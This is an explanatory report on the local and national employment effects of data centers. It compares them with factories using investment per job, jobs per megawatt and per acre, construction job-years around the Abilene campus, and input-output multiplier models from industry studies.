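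At the other extreme, an earlier edition of PwC's report for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, put direct employment at 603,000 in 2023. PwC counted everyone in the federal category for data processing and hosting, which also covers a lot of software and web services. Food & Water Watch points out that if this category measured data centers, Virginia should have about a third of the jobs, but it has 4%. PwC ranked California, Texas and Florida highest and Virginia ninth, which looks more like a ranking by population than by data centers.

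The research firm DCD Intelligence produced an estimate between these two, putting the American data center workforce at 108,500 in 2015, when the industry was much smaller. That count probably included many people who ran their own employers' computers. The true figure depends on whether they are counted, but under any sensible definition it is much closer to 23,000 than to 603,000.

### The "17 jobs per $1 million" comparison

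MinnPost's August 2026 fact brief, *Do data centers have low rates of permanent job creation*, compares Virginia's one job per $54 million with an Iowa project that had to create 31 jobs for $576 million, or one per $18.6 million. It also says that a $1 million investment supports 17 jobs on average across key sectors of the economy. Taken at face value, that is about 900 times as many jobs per dollar as a Virginia data center.

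The figure of 17 comes from Bell's *Understanding the True Benefits of Both Energy Efficiency and Job Creation*, an article in a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco journal. Bell's chart shows jobs per million dollars of revenue, rather than per million dollars of capital investment. Suppose a bakery cost $3 million to build and sells $1 million of bread a year. Bell's measure counts the people needed, at the bakery and its suppliers, to produce that year's bread. Investment per job divides the $3 million by the number of people the bakery employs. Bell also defines a job as one person's work for twelve months, so the 17 are job-years, and employing the same people next year means paying for them again.

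The figure of 17 jobs per $1 million can't describe capital investment. It would mean $59,000 per job, and the factory with the lowest investment per job in the project table costs five times that. By the same measure, manufacturing supports about 14 jobs per $1 million, according to *How Does Energy Efficiency Create Jobs?*, a fact sheet from ACEEE, the energy-efficiency group where Bell worked. At that rate, Becton Dickinson's $110 million investment would create 1,540 jobs, but the company expects 120.

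Data centers look much less unusual when they are measured the same way as other businesses. In *Data Centers*, a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, Pham and Donovan (2017) estimated that a typical large data center spends $18.5 million a year on operations and that this supports 157 jobs in the state, including those at suppliers and local shops. That is 8.5 jobs per $1 million of yearly spending, half of Bell's average. Even this figure may be too high, because Pham and Donovan used government data for the whole data processing industry, which includes businesses that need more staff than data centers do. MinnPost was right that data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost, but the 900-fold gap comes from comparing two different things.

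### Should the equipment count?

Because so much of a data center's equipment comes from elsewhere, a defender of the industry could fairly ask to exclude servers from the calculation of investment per permanent job.

Pham and Donovan seem to offer a way to exclude equipment from investment per job. Their summary splits the $215.5 million cost of a typical data center into land (6.2%), construction (20.9%) and "IT equipment" (72.9%). Removing 72.9% from El Paso's $33 million per job would leave about $9 million.

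But the label is misleading, and the subtraction would be a mistake. Pham and Donovan explain that the 72.9% covers the purchase and installation of cooling units, chillers, transformers, backup power supplies and generators, but not servers. They assume that half of this money goes to local workers for installation. They count $123.5 million of the $215.5 million, or 57%, as construction spending inside the state.

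El Paso's figure doesn't seem to include servers either. In July 2026 Meta brought in the investment firm BlackRock to finance the campus. Meta (2026) put the total development cost at about $14 billion, or $47 million for each of the 300 jobs. That covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, with no mention of servers. The Richland Parish figure probably leaves out most of the servers too, because it is only $10 million per megawatt, compared with El Paso's $14 million per megawatt for buildings and infrastructure alone.

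An accurate adjustment could make the biggest data centers look worse, because their announced costs may already omit the most expensive equipment. Amazon doesn't break down its totals, and if they include servers, its ratios might fall. Factories would need the same adjustment, since car companies buy robots and chip companies buy very expensive tools, often from far away. The conclusion doesn't depend on this adjustment, because even the mistaken figure of $9 million per job is ten times Hyundai's.

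Pham and Donovan's typical data center represents the industry of ten years ago better than today's. It spent $2.8 million a year on staff, enough for 40 people if each cost $70,000. The investment per job would then be $5.4 million, excluding servers. El Paso's $47 million per job is almost nine times as much. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but today's AI campuses clearly have far more capital per worker.

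### Jobs per megawatt and per acre

Investment per job has a more basic weakness as a guide for local officials, because the company makes the investment, not the county. If Meta spends $14 billion on a project that could have been built for $10 billion, the extra $4 billion costs El Paso nothing. El Paso does give up land and grid capacity.

Meta's El Paso campus covers 1,000 acres (Mendoza-Moyers, 2025, *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso*), and Toyota's battery plant covers 1,850 acres (ABC11, *Toyota investing $13.9B, creating 5,100 jobs in North Carolina*). The Richland Parish acreage in the table is from Meta's original plan, so the jobs per acre there would be lower if the site has grown.

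| Site | Permanent jobs | Megawatts | Jobs per megawatt | Acres | Jobs per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 2,250 | 0.4 |
| Meta, El Paso | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| All Virginia data centers | 8,000 | 5,050 | 1.6 | 7,200 | 1.1 |
| Toyota, Liberty | 5,100 | Not available | Not available | 1,850 | 2.8 |

The new campuses have far fewer workers per megawatt than Virginia's existing data centers. Recent growth within Virginia also added fewer jobs per megawatt, though the difference is smaller. Food & Water Watch divided the 2,148 jobs that Virginia gained in data processing and hosting by the 1,910 megawatts of data centers that the utility Dominion Energy connected in 2023 and 2024, and got 1.1 jobs per megawatt. The jobs figure includes other businesses, so the data centers' own rate was probably lower.

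Toyota's plant should have about nine times as many jobs per acre as El Paso's campus, but only two and a half times as many as Virginia's data centers. A data center on a small suburban lot can therefore be a defensible use of land. Acreage is a rough measure, because companies often buy more land than they build on. Factories also have more jobs per square foot of floor space, a measure that avoids this problem. Hyundai plans one worker per 1,900 square feet at its Georgia plant, and Meta plans about one per 10,000 at its Richland Parish data center.

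The gap is largest for electricity. Hyundai had 2,112 people at its main Georgia plant in August 2026. If the plant used 18 megawatts, JLARC's figure for a mid-sized car assembly plant, it would have 117 jobs per megawatt. It may well use more, but even at 100 megawatts it would have 21 jobs per megawatt, 70 times El Paso's rate. Food & Water Watch equates one megawatt with the electricity used by about 700 Virginia homes. By that conversion, El Paso would use as much electricity per permanent job as more than 2,000 homes. This electricity use matters less if the company pays for new power plants.

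### Promises and confirmed hires

Officials sometimes describe plans as results. When Amazon announced its latest Mississippi projects in April 2026, the head of the state's development authority said in the press release that the company had already "invested $25 billion and created 2,000 high-quality jobs". Elsewhere, the release described both numbers as plans, and Amazon had announced nearly half of the money only that day.

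Illinois has some of the better records. To get the state's tax exemption, a data center must provide an independent accountant's report showing that it has made the required investment and hired the minimum number of people, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2022 Annual Report*. Companies then report their jobs every year. By the end of 2024, the program's 27 projects had created 534 of a projected 591 permanent jobs (90%), according to the University of Illinois' *Data center growth in Illinois spurs debate over energy reliability and affordability*. All of the jobs pay at least 120% of the average wage in their county.

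Capitol News Illinois reported that by the end of 2025 developers had committed to 34 data centers, $10.7 billion of investment and 731 jobs, or $14.6 million per job and about 20 jobs per project. In Ohio, a state spreadsheet obtained by Signal Ohio lists 1,058 promised jobs for Amazon and about 30 for each of the other facilities. The figures of 20 and 30 are well below the 50 workers in JLARC's typical building, possibly because the agreements leave out contractors. They suggest that campuses with hundreds of jobs are unusual, and that a town with an ordinary proposal should expect a few dozen.

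Factory projects come with larger job commitments than data centers but are further from meeting them. The Current GA's *Hyundai suppliers make hiring progress in exchange for public incentives* (2026) used progress reports to compare hires with commitments around Hyundai's plant. In June 2026, Hyundai and its on-site affiliates had 4,365 of their promised 8,500 workers and had until 2031 to hire the rest. Nine nearby suppliers had about 1,665 of 5,200 promised workers. Some were doing well, such as Joon Georgia with 430 of 630, but the car-door maker PHA had 34 of 403 and a 2029 deadline. Toyota had 2,500 of its promised 5,100 battery workers in November 2025.

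The factories are still hiring, and a promise of 20 jobs is much easier to keep than one of 8,500, so these figures don't show that data centers are better than factories at keeping their promises. Even if Hyundai never hired another person, its site would have eight times as many workers as the whole Illinois program had at the end of 2024. Its investment per job would be $1.7 million, a small fraction of any data center's.

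Some promised jobs disappear before hiring starts, in other industries as well as data centers. At the meeting where it approved Ark's 10 jobs, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority also cut one company's commitment from 75 jobs to 28, raised another's from 80 to 195, and canceled four approvals because the companies had never signed their agreements (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Ark's jobs are expected to pay an average of $110,000. Six manufacturers that won tax credits that day promised between 60 and 400 jobs each, at average salaries of about $50,000 to $80,000. The largest of them would create 40 times as many jobs as Ark, with 18 times the payroll.

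Virginia has the most data centers, but its public records make companies' promises hard to check. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Interim status report on Data Center Retail Sales & Use Tax Exemption* (2020) lists whether each company has reached the legal minimum of 50 jobs and $150 million of investment. Companies that fall short have to repay the tax. But the report doesn't show how far a company has exceeded the minimum, so a "yes" for jobs could mean 51 workers or 500. The state's reporting form, the *Annual Performance Report*, says the Partnership will publish final results in ranges or totals where possible. State law allows the Partnership to publish each operator's job creation alongside a range for its investment. With those figures, anyone could redo Food & Water Watch's calculation using actual hires.

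## Construction jobs: how many, for how long and for whom

Most of the jobs in a data center announcement are in construction. Skinner reports that Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the busiest stage of its El Paso build, about 13 times the permanent staff. In northwest Louisiana, Amazon expects 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones, a ratio of three to one. The projects may differ that much, or the companies may be counting workers differently. Companies rarely say whether a construction figure is the number of workers on the busiest day, on an average day or over the whole project.

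### From bare ground to running servers

Equipment operators clear and level the land first, and laborers dig trenches for pipes and cables. Concrete crews pour the foundations, ironworkers put up the steel frame, and roofers close the building in. The workforce grows fastest after that, when electricians install transformers, backup power and cable while pipefitters and welders connect the cooling system. Engineers then test everything before the data center's operator switches on the servers.

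Electricians are the most important trade in data center construction. Their union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, estimates that electrical subcontractors get 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget, according to The Texas Tribune. Some of that money presumably pays for equipment, so the electricians' share of the wages could be lower.

A single building takes a little over a year to build. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Abilene Building 9* (2025), a registration for part of the campus in Abilene, Texas, lists work from February 2026 to April 2027. The $6.3 billion cost is far too high for an empty shell, so those 14 months probably include installing much of the power and cooling equipment. Work on the next building starts 18 days later, according to the department's *Abilene Building 10* (2025). Fitting out a much smaller building, whose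 shell already exists, also takes 14 months, according to its *Abilene Campus Core Building* (2025).

If a contractor starts each building several months after the last, the concrete crew can move from one to the next and the total workforce stays fairly steady. Two buildings that start 18 days apart will need most of their electricians in the same months, which raises peak employment.

The workforce might rise and fall like this on a hypothetical campus that takes three years to build and has 4,000 workers in its busiest month.

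| Months | Main work | Main trades | Average workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Land clearing, trenches, foundations | Equipment operators, laborers, concrete crews | 500 |
| 7–12 | Frames, walls and roofs | Ironworkers, carpenters, roofers | 1,500 |
| 13–18 | Power and cooling in the first buildings | Electricians, pipefitters, welders | 3,000 |
| 19–24 | Power and cooling in most buildings, first data halls | Electricians, pipefitters, cable installers | 3,800 |
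| 25–30 | Remaining data halls, testing | Electricians, cable installers, test engineers | 2,400 |
| 31–36 | Final testing and repairs | Test engineers, electricians | 800 |

The project employs an average of 2,000 construction workers over the three years, half the peak of 4,000. The company can truthfully announce 4,000 construction jobs, but a restaurant owner who expects 4,000 extra customers for three years will get far fewer.

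### Comparing builders with permanent staff

A project that employs an average of 2,000 construction workers for three years provides 6,000 job-years, as many as 300 permanent jobs provide over 20 years. Meta's figures for its El Paso campus are 4,000 construction workers at the peak and 300 permanent jobs afterwards. If construction there also averages about 2,000 workers over three years, building the campus will take about as much labor as running it for 20 years.

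Construction wages come before those from permanent jobs, and most people would rather have money sooner. If each year of delay makes a job-year worth 3% less, the 6,000 construction job-years are worth about 5,700 today and the permanent ones about 4,100. But a town can plan schools and apartments more easily around 300 steady jobs than around a construction workforce that goes from 500 to 4,000 and back to zero.

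The equivalence also doesn't account for where the workers live. Someone who works at a data center for 20 years has to live within driving distance, but an electrician helping to build it can live in a trailer for six months and send most of the pay to a family in another state. If half of the builders came from outside the area, residents would get 3,000 job-years, equal to 150 jobs lasting 20 years each. Some of those residents would have been working on other projects anyway, so the net gain would be smaller.

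National totals are even harder to interpret. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, projected 4.7 million temporary construction jobs from data centers, according to CBS News. The American construction industry employs around eight million people, so the projection can't mean that 4.7 million builders would be working on data centers at once. It may be a sum of job-years, or include workers at suppliers.

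### How many people built Abilene?

Abilene is a city of more than 100,000 people, about three hours' drive west of Dallas. The developer Crusoe began building there in 2024, and the site became the first campus of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build $500 billion of AI data centers.

The city soon became a standard example of how few people a data center employs. In *The AI data-center boom is a job-creation bust*, Dotan (2025) reported that 1,500 people were building the first data center and that about 100 would work there afterwards. A cheese-packaging plant in the same city, which broke ground in 2021, was expected to employ 500. The data center would take up more than three times as much space as the cheese plant but employ about a fifth as many people.

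That comparison was fair for the first phase, but the campus has grown from two buildings to eight. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reports that Oracle representatives now expect 1,000 long-term jobs, twice the cheese plant's workforce. The campus would also have about 14 times the plant's floor space, so the plant would still employ about seven times as many people per square foot.

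The number of builders has risen too, partly because companies have changed what they count.

| Date | Construction workers | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Over 1,000 | People on site at the time | Advisor Perspectives |
| February 2025 | About 1,500 | People building the first data center | Dotan |
| September 2025 | Over 6,400 | People on site every day | Oracle |
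| March 2026 | Over 8,000 | Everyone who had worked on the project so far | Pitcock |
| August 2026 | 9,000 | "Immediate construction jobs," with no definition | Hunt and colleagues |

The 9,000 is probably cumulative, since it is only slightly higher than the total five months earlier. The daily workforce seems to have been about two-thirds of that; one interviewee in Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* put it at 6,000 "give or take". The jobs included in the figures have also changed at Oracle's other Texas site, in Shackelford County. In September 2025, the company expected more than 5,000 people there "across construction and ongoing operations", but by March 2026 Pitcock was using 5,000 for construction alone.

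Job-years are more informative than any of these headcounts. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), a study of the eight buildings, estimated 9,603 job-years in the local construction industry. The headcounts make that estimate plausible. If the crew averaged 1,000 in late 2024, climbed steadily to 6,400 by September 2025 and then stayed near 6,000 for a year, the total would be about 9,000 job-years by September 2026, with some work still to do.

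Whether construction provides most of the work at Abilene depends on the number of permanent jobs. With 1,000 permanent workers, operations would surpass the 9,603 job-years of construction in less than ten years. But *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) reports that the city's tax agreements require only a little over 400 jobs. With 400 workers it would take 24 years, and with Construction Owners' estimate of about 300 it would take 32. In September 2025, Oracle expected nearly 1,700 jobs, but that figure included a nearby expansion. Abilene can be fairly confident of 400 jobs, and any beyond that are a forecast.

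### Who gained in Abilene, and who paid

Local electricians could earn more by working on the data center. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical company in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that he pays $20 an hour and that the data center pays $35, plus overtime and a daily living allowance. Over a year of full-time work, the difference is $31,200 before overtime. A builder working full-time at $35 an hour also earns more than the $57,600 a year that the tax agreements require for permanent staff.

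Wristen lost five workers this way, some of whom had been with the company for years. A gross count would include them as five new data center jobs, although all five already had work. Wristen then hired apprentices straight out of high school, who cost the company time and money for their first four or five months. If those apprentices would otherwise have had worse jobs or none, the data center did indirectly create some opportunities. Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026), a summary of a symposium, rightly warns that new jobs are hard to distinguish from workers moving between jobs within construction.

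Data center construction has hurt homebuilders. Gene Lantrip, who builds houses in Abilene, said each house now takes two months longer because the electrical subcontractor has lost so many people. Texas now has agreements with Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas so that electricians licensed there don't have to qualify again. That should help homebuilders keep their crews, but it also means that more of the data center wages will go to people from other states.

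The head of Abilene's housing authority told Chow that the city was already short of about 5,600 homes before thousands of out-of-state builders came. By February 2026 nearly every motel and RV park was full, some data center workers were living in their cars, and the average rent was $2,395 a month, up $1,000 in a year. Hunt and colleagues reported that the average rent had reached almost $2,600 by August.

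An extra $1,000 a month in rent is 29% of the pay of someone who works full-time at $20 an hour. An electrician who went from that wage to $35 an hour at the data center earned $2,600 more a month and could absorb the increase. Landlords also gained. Poor tenants who got nothing from the construction boom were hurt most. The share of people with rent vouchers whom the housing authority placed within 90 days fell from 80% to about half. Mike Prado, who works at a homeless shelter, said that families with children were now asking for beds.

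The data center probably contributed to the rise in Abilene's rents, which climbed quickly just as thousands of workers arrived. It isn't the only cause. Abilene also has three universities and an air force base, and Prado told Hunt and colleagues that the data center might not be at fault.

Businesses had mixed results. The head of the chamber of commerce told Chow that the city's sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40% above its average for the previous four years. Inflation would have raised revenue somewhat anyway, but 40% is a large increase. In Oracle's *Mid-Sized and Mighty* (2026), the head of Abilene's development corporation described packed hotels and a taxi owner who had two vehicles and rented six more. Oracle published that interview to promote the project, and it describes only businesses that did well. When Hunt and colleagues went downtown, a brewery employee had noticed many more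 customers, but workers at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen hadn't.

This spending will shrink when the builders leave. Even if the site has 1,000 permanent workers, that would be less than a sixth of the number of people there in September 2025. The taxi owner can return the rented cars, but someone who has just built a motel can't cut back as easily. Owners of new apartments should still find tenants because of the long-standing housing shortage.

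### Smaller towns and worker camps

Abilene is fairly large for a place taking in a workforce like this. Microsoft expects more than 6,000 builders at the peak of its project in Pecos, a much smaller Texas town, and "hundreds" of permanent staff. The local building trades could supply only a small part of that crew. In Graham, Texas, another possible data center site, a housing analysis found about 30 vacant houses. Olney Enterprise's *Data Center Boom Could Magnify Graham Housing Shortage* (2026) reports that officials and residents fear thousands of temporary workers will need them.

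Developers increasingly house construction workers in temporary villages known as man camps, as oil companies did during the shale boom. Some offer free steaks and golf simulators to attract electricians, welders and pipefitters, according to The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026). Bisnow describes a 31-acre village for people building Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

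Camps are a sensible way to protect local tenants, and Abilene would probably have been better off with more of them earlier. But they also reduce what the town earns, because builders eat free meals at the camp instead of buying dinner downtown, and the rent goes to a lodging company that may be based in another state. A county that asks for a camp should lower its estimate of how many restaurant and hotel jobs the project will support.

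### Is it better than building a factory?

A very large factory can also need thousands of builders, in many of the same trades. It will probably need more millwrights, who install production machinery, and spend a smaller share of its budget on electrical work. So a data center may be better for a region where many electricians are looking for work, but few regions are in that position now.

The data center's main advantage is speed. Oracle reported that OpenAI was using the first Abilene building less than a year after construction began, while Micron's first chip factory in New York will take about four years. Wages come sooner from a data center, but building faster also requires more workers at the peak. If the hypothetical campus took six years instead of three, the same 6,000 job-years would need an average of 1,000 workers instead of 2,000. Local contractors could fill more of those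 jobs, and an apprentice who started on the first day could be a qualified electrician by the end.

Factories can provide long construction careers too. Micron plans to keep adding factories on its New York site until 2045.

Factories and data centers differ most after the builders leave. Hyundai's Georgia plant, with its planned 8,500 workers, would provide more work in 14 months than the Perryman Group expected from all the construction in Abilene. Those workers would also need homes, so a developer who put up apartments for the builders would have tenants afterwards. Not every factory adds so many jobs; the $110 million syringe plant expansion in Nebraska will add only about 120. But a county that could get either a large car plant or a large data center shouldn't choose the data center for its construction jobs.

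### Can construction become steady work?

The best case for these jobs is that a skilled builder can stay employed by working on a series of buildings within driving distance. A critic quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) says construction takes "a year or two". That is about right for a single building, but Abilene's builders started in 2024 and won't finish until 2027. Nearby Shackelford County is getting ten more buildings, so an electrician living in Abilene could plausibly work on data centers for most of a decade without moving.

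A continuous series of data center projects matters most for apprentices, because an electrician usually needs four or five years of training. "The next generation is being made on those projects daily," one interviewee told Salon (2026). Apprentices need many projects in a row to get licensed, since a single building takes only 14 months. Their licenses will still be useful if data center construction stops.

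Union agreements can improve the jobs further by setting wages, benefits and the number of apprentices. Pitcock expects local unions to fill many of the roughly 4,000 construction jobs at each of Oracle's campuses in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Members of a local union may still live far from the site, since a branch often covers many counties. Building unions often support data centers at public meetings, partly because their members gain from the work even when the site is 100 miles away. The host town gains much less from a member who drives home to another county each night.

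Steady work also depends on companies continuing to build. If demand for AI computing falls short of expectations, the campuses in Abilene and Shackelford County could stop expanding at the same time, and electricians who had planned to move from one to the other would have work at neither. The Salon interviewee expected many data center builders to have to look for work elsewhere once construction ended, and pointed out that a power plant would keep hundreds of electricians after it opened.

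Refitting could keep some construction workers employed, because the denser servers that replace the old ones every 41 months or so may need new cables, pipes and cooling equipment. If each refit of a building needed 200 builders for four months, a campus with eight buildings would average about 156 full-time construction jobs, half the number of Meta's permanent staff in El Paso. But if the new servers can use the existing power and cooling, refits will mostly need server technicians and provide very little work for electricians.

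## Economic models that predict thousands of jobs

The largest job figures in the data center debate come from economic models. These figures include permanent staff and construction workers, plus indirect and induced jobs, which nobody counts individually. A consultant enters the project's expected purchases and number of employees, and the software estimates how many other jobs will result.

Most of these studies use an input-output model, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The arithmetic is sound and fairly simple, but the results depend heavily on the consultant's inputs and the model's assumptions about local workers and suppliers.

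### How an input-output model works

The model starts with a table of what industries buy from each other. Suppose a county has only two industries: maintenance firms, which repair buildings and equipment, and service firms, such as shops, truckers and accountants. The table shows their sales for one year in millions of dollars. "Final buyers" means households, governments and anyone else outside the two industries.

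| Seller | To maintenance firms | To service firms | To final buyers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance firms | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Service firms | 20 | 40 | 140 | 200 |

For every dollar of sales, maintenance firms and service firms each buy 10 cents of maintenance and 20 cents of services in the county. The other 70 cents goes to wages, profits, taxes and purchases from outside the county.

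A data center now opens and spends $7 million a year on local maintenance. The maintenance firms buy another $2.1 million of maintenance and services. The firms that receive this money spend $0.63 million on their own purchases, and each later round is 30% of the one before. Including the initial $7 million, sales total $10 million a year, with $8 million going to maintenance firms and $2 million to service firms.

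Leontief's formula adds up the rounds in one step:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

- f is final demand, the list of what final buyers purchase from each industry. The data center adds 7 for maintenance and 0 for services.
- x is the list of total sales that each industry must make to meet that demand.
- A is the grid of purchases per dollar of sales. Its first row is 0.1 and 0.1, and its second row is 0.2 and 0.2.
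- I is the identity matrix, a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It works like the number 1 in ordinary multiplication.
- The ⁻¹ means the inverse, which is the matrix version of dividing by something.

The formula comes from basic accounting. An industry's total sales equal what it sells to other industries (Ax) plus what it sells to final buyers (f), so x = Ax + f. Solving for x gives the formula. For this county, (I − A)⁻¹ is:

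| | Per $1 of demand for maintenance | Per $1 of demand for services |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance sales | $1.14 | $0.14 |
| Service sales | $0.29 | $1.29 |

Multiplying the first column by $7 million gives the same $8 million and $2 million.

The model then turns sales into jobs. If both industries employ 10 people per $1 million of sales, the extra $10 million supports 100 indirect jobs.

Estimating induced jobs requires an assumption about household spending. Suppose the data center has 50 workers who earn $60,000 each, and its suppliers have 100 workers who earn $50,000 each. If they spend 28% of their combined $8 million in pay at local service firms, that supports 32 more jobs, or 40 once the people in those jobs spend their own pay. Together with the 50 data center jobs and 100 supplier jobs, that makes 190 jobs, a multiplier of 3.8.

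### Why a small staff can have a large multiplier

Replace the data center with a factory that buys the same $7 million of maintenance but employs 250 people at the same pay.

| | Data center | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 50 | 250 |
| Indirect jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Induced jobs | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 190 | 450 |
| Multiplier | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The data center has twice the factory's multiplier but less than half as many jobs. Its multiplier is high mainly because the denominator, the number of people it employs directly, is small. When a company advertises a high multiplier, the figure may only reflect how few people it employs.

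Maryland Tech Council's *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025), by the consulting firm Sage Policy Group, shows the same effect within a single project. It models a 300 MW data center in Prince George's County. Sage expects the running data center to employ 100 people on site, and IMPLAN's software adds 153 indirect and 56 induced jobs across the state, for a multiplier of 3.1. For construction, the study estimates 3,365 direct job-years and 1,441 elsewhere, for a multiplier of only 1.4. The model assumes $527,000 of sales for each worker in the running data center but $214,000 for each construction worker, so each permanent worker comes with much more spending on other things.

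Large purchases support many local jobs only if the suppliers are nearby and need a lot of workers. Data centers buy a lot of electricity, and power companies employ few people relative to their revenue. Some economists adjust for this. Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development*, which covers a site in Georgia that could draw 600 MW, changed IMPLAN's standard spending pattern to reflect the electricity use. Sage used the standard pattern, and its results for the Maryland site include 21 jobs at management consulting firms and 11 at employment agencies. Those are plausible suppliers to a software company, but a data center probably needs fewer consultants.

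### What the industry's studies predict

The biggest totals come from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the Data Center Coalition paid for. It covers the whole country in 2024 and arrives at about 5.5 million jobs:

- 1,005,080 direct jobs in the industry
- 2,778,900 indirect and induced jobs from running it
- 1,711,120 indirect and induced jobs from capital spending, meaning buildings and equipment

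The multiplier is 5.5, so each direct job goes with 4.5 others. Without capital spending, the multiplier falls to 3.8. The capital spending figure includes not only builders but also people who make and deliver servers and people who sell lunch to all these workers. Construction accounts for only 3.7% of all the indirect and induced jobs, or about 166,000.

PwC's figures also show that the building boom had added few permanent jobs by 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, jobs from capital spending rose by 56%, while direct jobs rose by 300 nationwide.

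The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, modeled a single 50 MW data center in *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026). It predicts more than 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction, or 10,400 job-years, and then 740 jobs statewide for 20 years. The web page for the Chamber's full study, *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026), calls the same 740 jobs "local careers", which a county official could easily take to mean jobs in the county. The Chamber's estimate of operating jobs also varies by state, with 635 in Arkansas and 1,122 in Arizona.

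At Virginia's average of 1.6 workers per MW, a 50 MW site would employ 80 people, so about nine in ten of the Chamber's 740 jobs would be outside the site. The Chamber's total is also hard to reconcile with Sage's estimate of 309 operating jobs for a site six times as large. Per megawatt, the Chamber's estimate is 14 times as high as Sage's, though neither the Chamber nor Sage has an obvious reason to be pessimistic about data centers.

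Different software may explain some of that gap. The Chamber used a model from the company REMI, which combines input-output tables with equations for wages, prices and migration. Such a model can account for competition for workers, which should normally lower the job total, and for jobs created when governments spend the extra tax revenue, which would raise it. But the inputs probably matter more than the software. For an Apple data center in Iowa, the state's revenue department entered about $655 million of construction, $600 million of computers and 27 direct jobs by 2020, according to REMI (2026). With inputs like those, any large job total has to come from the purchases, and a small change in the share of the money that stays in Iowa can change the total by more than the number of permanent staff.

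Brazil's best-known estimate handles this problem well. It comes from *Brasil como Hub de Infraestrutura Digital* (2026), by FGV Projetos, the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institute. A 100 MW AI data center in Brazil would cost 25 billion reais, including 20 billion for the customer's computers. FGV Projetos excludes those computers and the operator's imported equipment. It enters only the 3.6 billion reais that reaches Brazilian firms, which gives 12,560 direct and indirect jobs. Input-output results rise in proportion to spending, so entering all 25 billion would have given about 87,000.

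In *Data Centers*, a November 2026 paper on Brazil, Elzo Brito dos Santos Filho explains that the 12,560 jobs are in construction and installation. Dos Santos Filho reports 1,860 permanent jobs from the same study, which the data center company Scala and the firm Norgás commissioned. If all 1,860 workers were on site, the data center would have 12 times as many workers per megawatt as Virginia's data centers, so the figure probably includes jobs at suppliers.

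| Study | What it models | Building phase | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Whole US industry, 2024 | 1.7 million jobs from capital spending | 3.8 million jobs, 1 million of them direct |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | One 50 MW site | 5,200 jobs a year for two years | 740 jobs |
| FGV Projetos | One 100 MW AI site in Brazil | 12,560 jobs | 1,860 jobs |
| Maryland Tech Council | One 300 MW site | 4,807 job-years | 309 jobs |

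### Why national counts run from 23,000 to over a million

Estimates of direct jobs, before any multiplier, range from Food & Water Watch's minimum of 23,000 to PwC's 1 million, mostly because they include different people.

| Direct jobs | Year | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 2024 | People who work at data centers, scaled up from Virginia |
| 603,900 | 2023 | Everyone in the federal industry category for data processing and hosting |
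| 1,004,780 | 2023 | The same category, plus people at other IT firms who provide similar services |

The second figure is from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) and the third is from its 2026 edition. Both are for 2023, so the two-thirds increase in PwC's count of direct jobs comes from a broader definition of the industry rather than new hiring. PwC argues that many firms outside the official category now do the same work as those inside it, such as keeping servers running for clients. The broader definition is reasonable, but it adds even more people who don't work in data centers to the count.

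The total for 2023, including indirect and induced jobs, barely changed between the two editions, from 4.68 million to 4.71 million, because three large revisions nearly canceled out. Direct jobs rose by 401,000, jobs from capital spending rose by 480,000, and other indirect and induced jobs fell by 845,000. The similar totals therefore don't show that the estimate is reliable. Part of the fall makes sense, because PwC may now count some former suppliers as part of the industry itself. PwC also had new capital spending estimates and an updated version of IMPLAN's model.

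PwC's figure of a million jobs is a fair estimate of how many Americans provide computing services, including programmers and support staff who may not work in a data center. But it doesn't show how many people a single site will employ. If Virginia has a third of the country's capacity, PwC's count works out at 66 direct jobs per megawatt nationwide, compared with 1.6 in Virginia's data centers. A county that applied PwC's rate to a proposed 100 MW data center would expect 6,600 direct jobs.

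### A data center and a factory with the same floor area

Local officials often have one good industrial site and want to know whether to give it to a data center or wait for a manufacturer. *Comparative Economic Impacts of Data Centers and Manufacturing Centers in Ohio* (Magill, 2025) tries to answer that question. The article appeared in a newsletter from the law firm Vorys and is based on a study that Chris Magill wrote with a colleague, James Maples. Magill works for Vista Site Selection, which helps companies find sites.

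The study used IMPLAN's model to compare two imaginary buildings of 250,000 square feet each, a data center with 80 workers and a factory with 250. It scaled their spending from the spending per square foot of real projects that Vista had analyzed. Construction spending runs over five years and equipment spending over ten. The factory represents an average of all manufacturing, and the data center spends 40% of its operating budget on energy.

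| | Data center | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on site | 80 | 250 |
| Job multiplier, excluding construction | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| Jobs in operation (workers × multiplier) | 182 | 715 |
| All jobs, including construction | 9,691 | 3,712 |
| Economic output | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Contribution to Ohio's GDP | $1 billion | $477 million |

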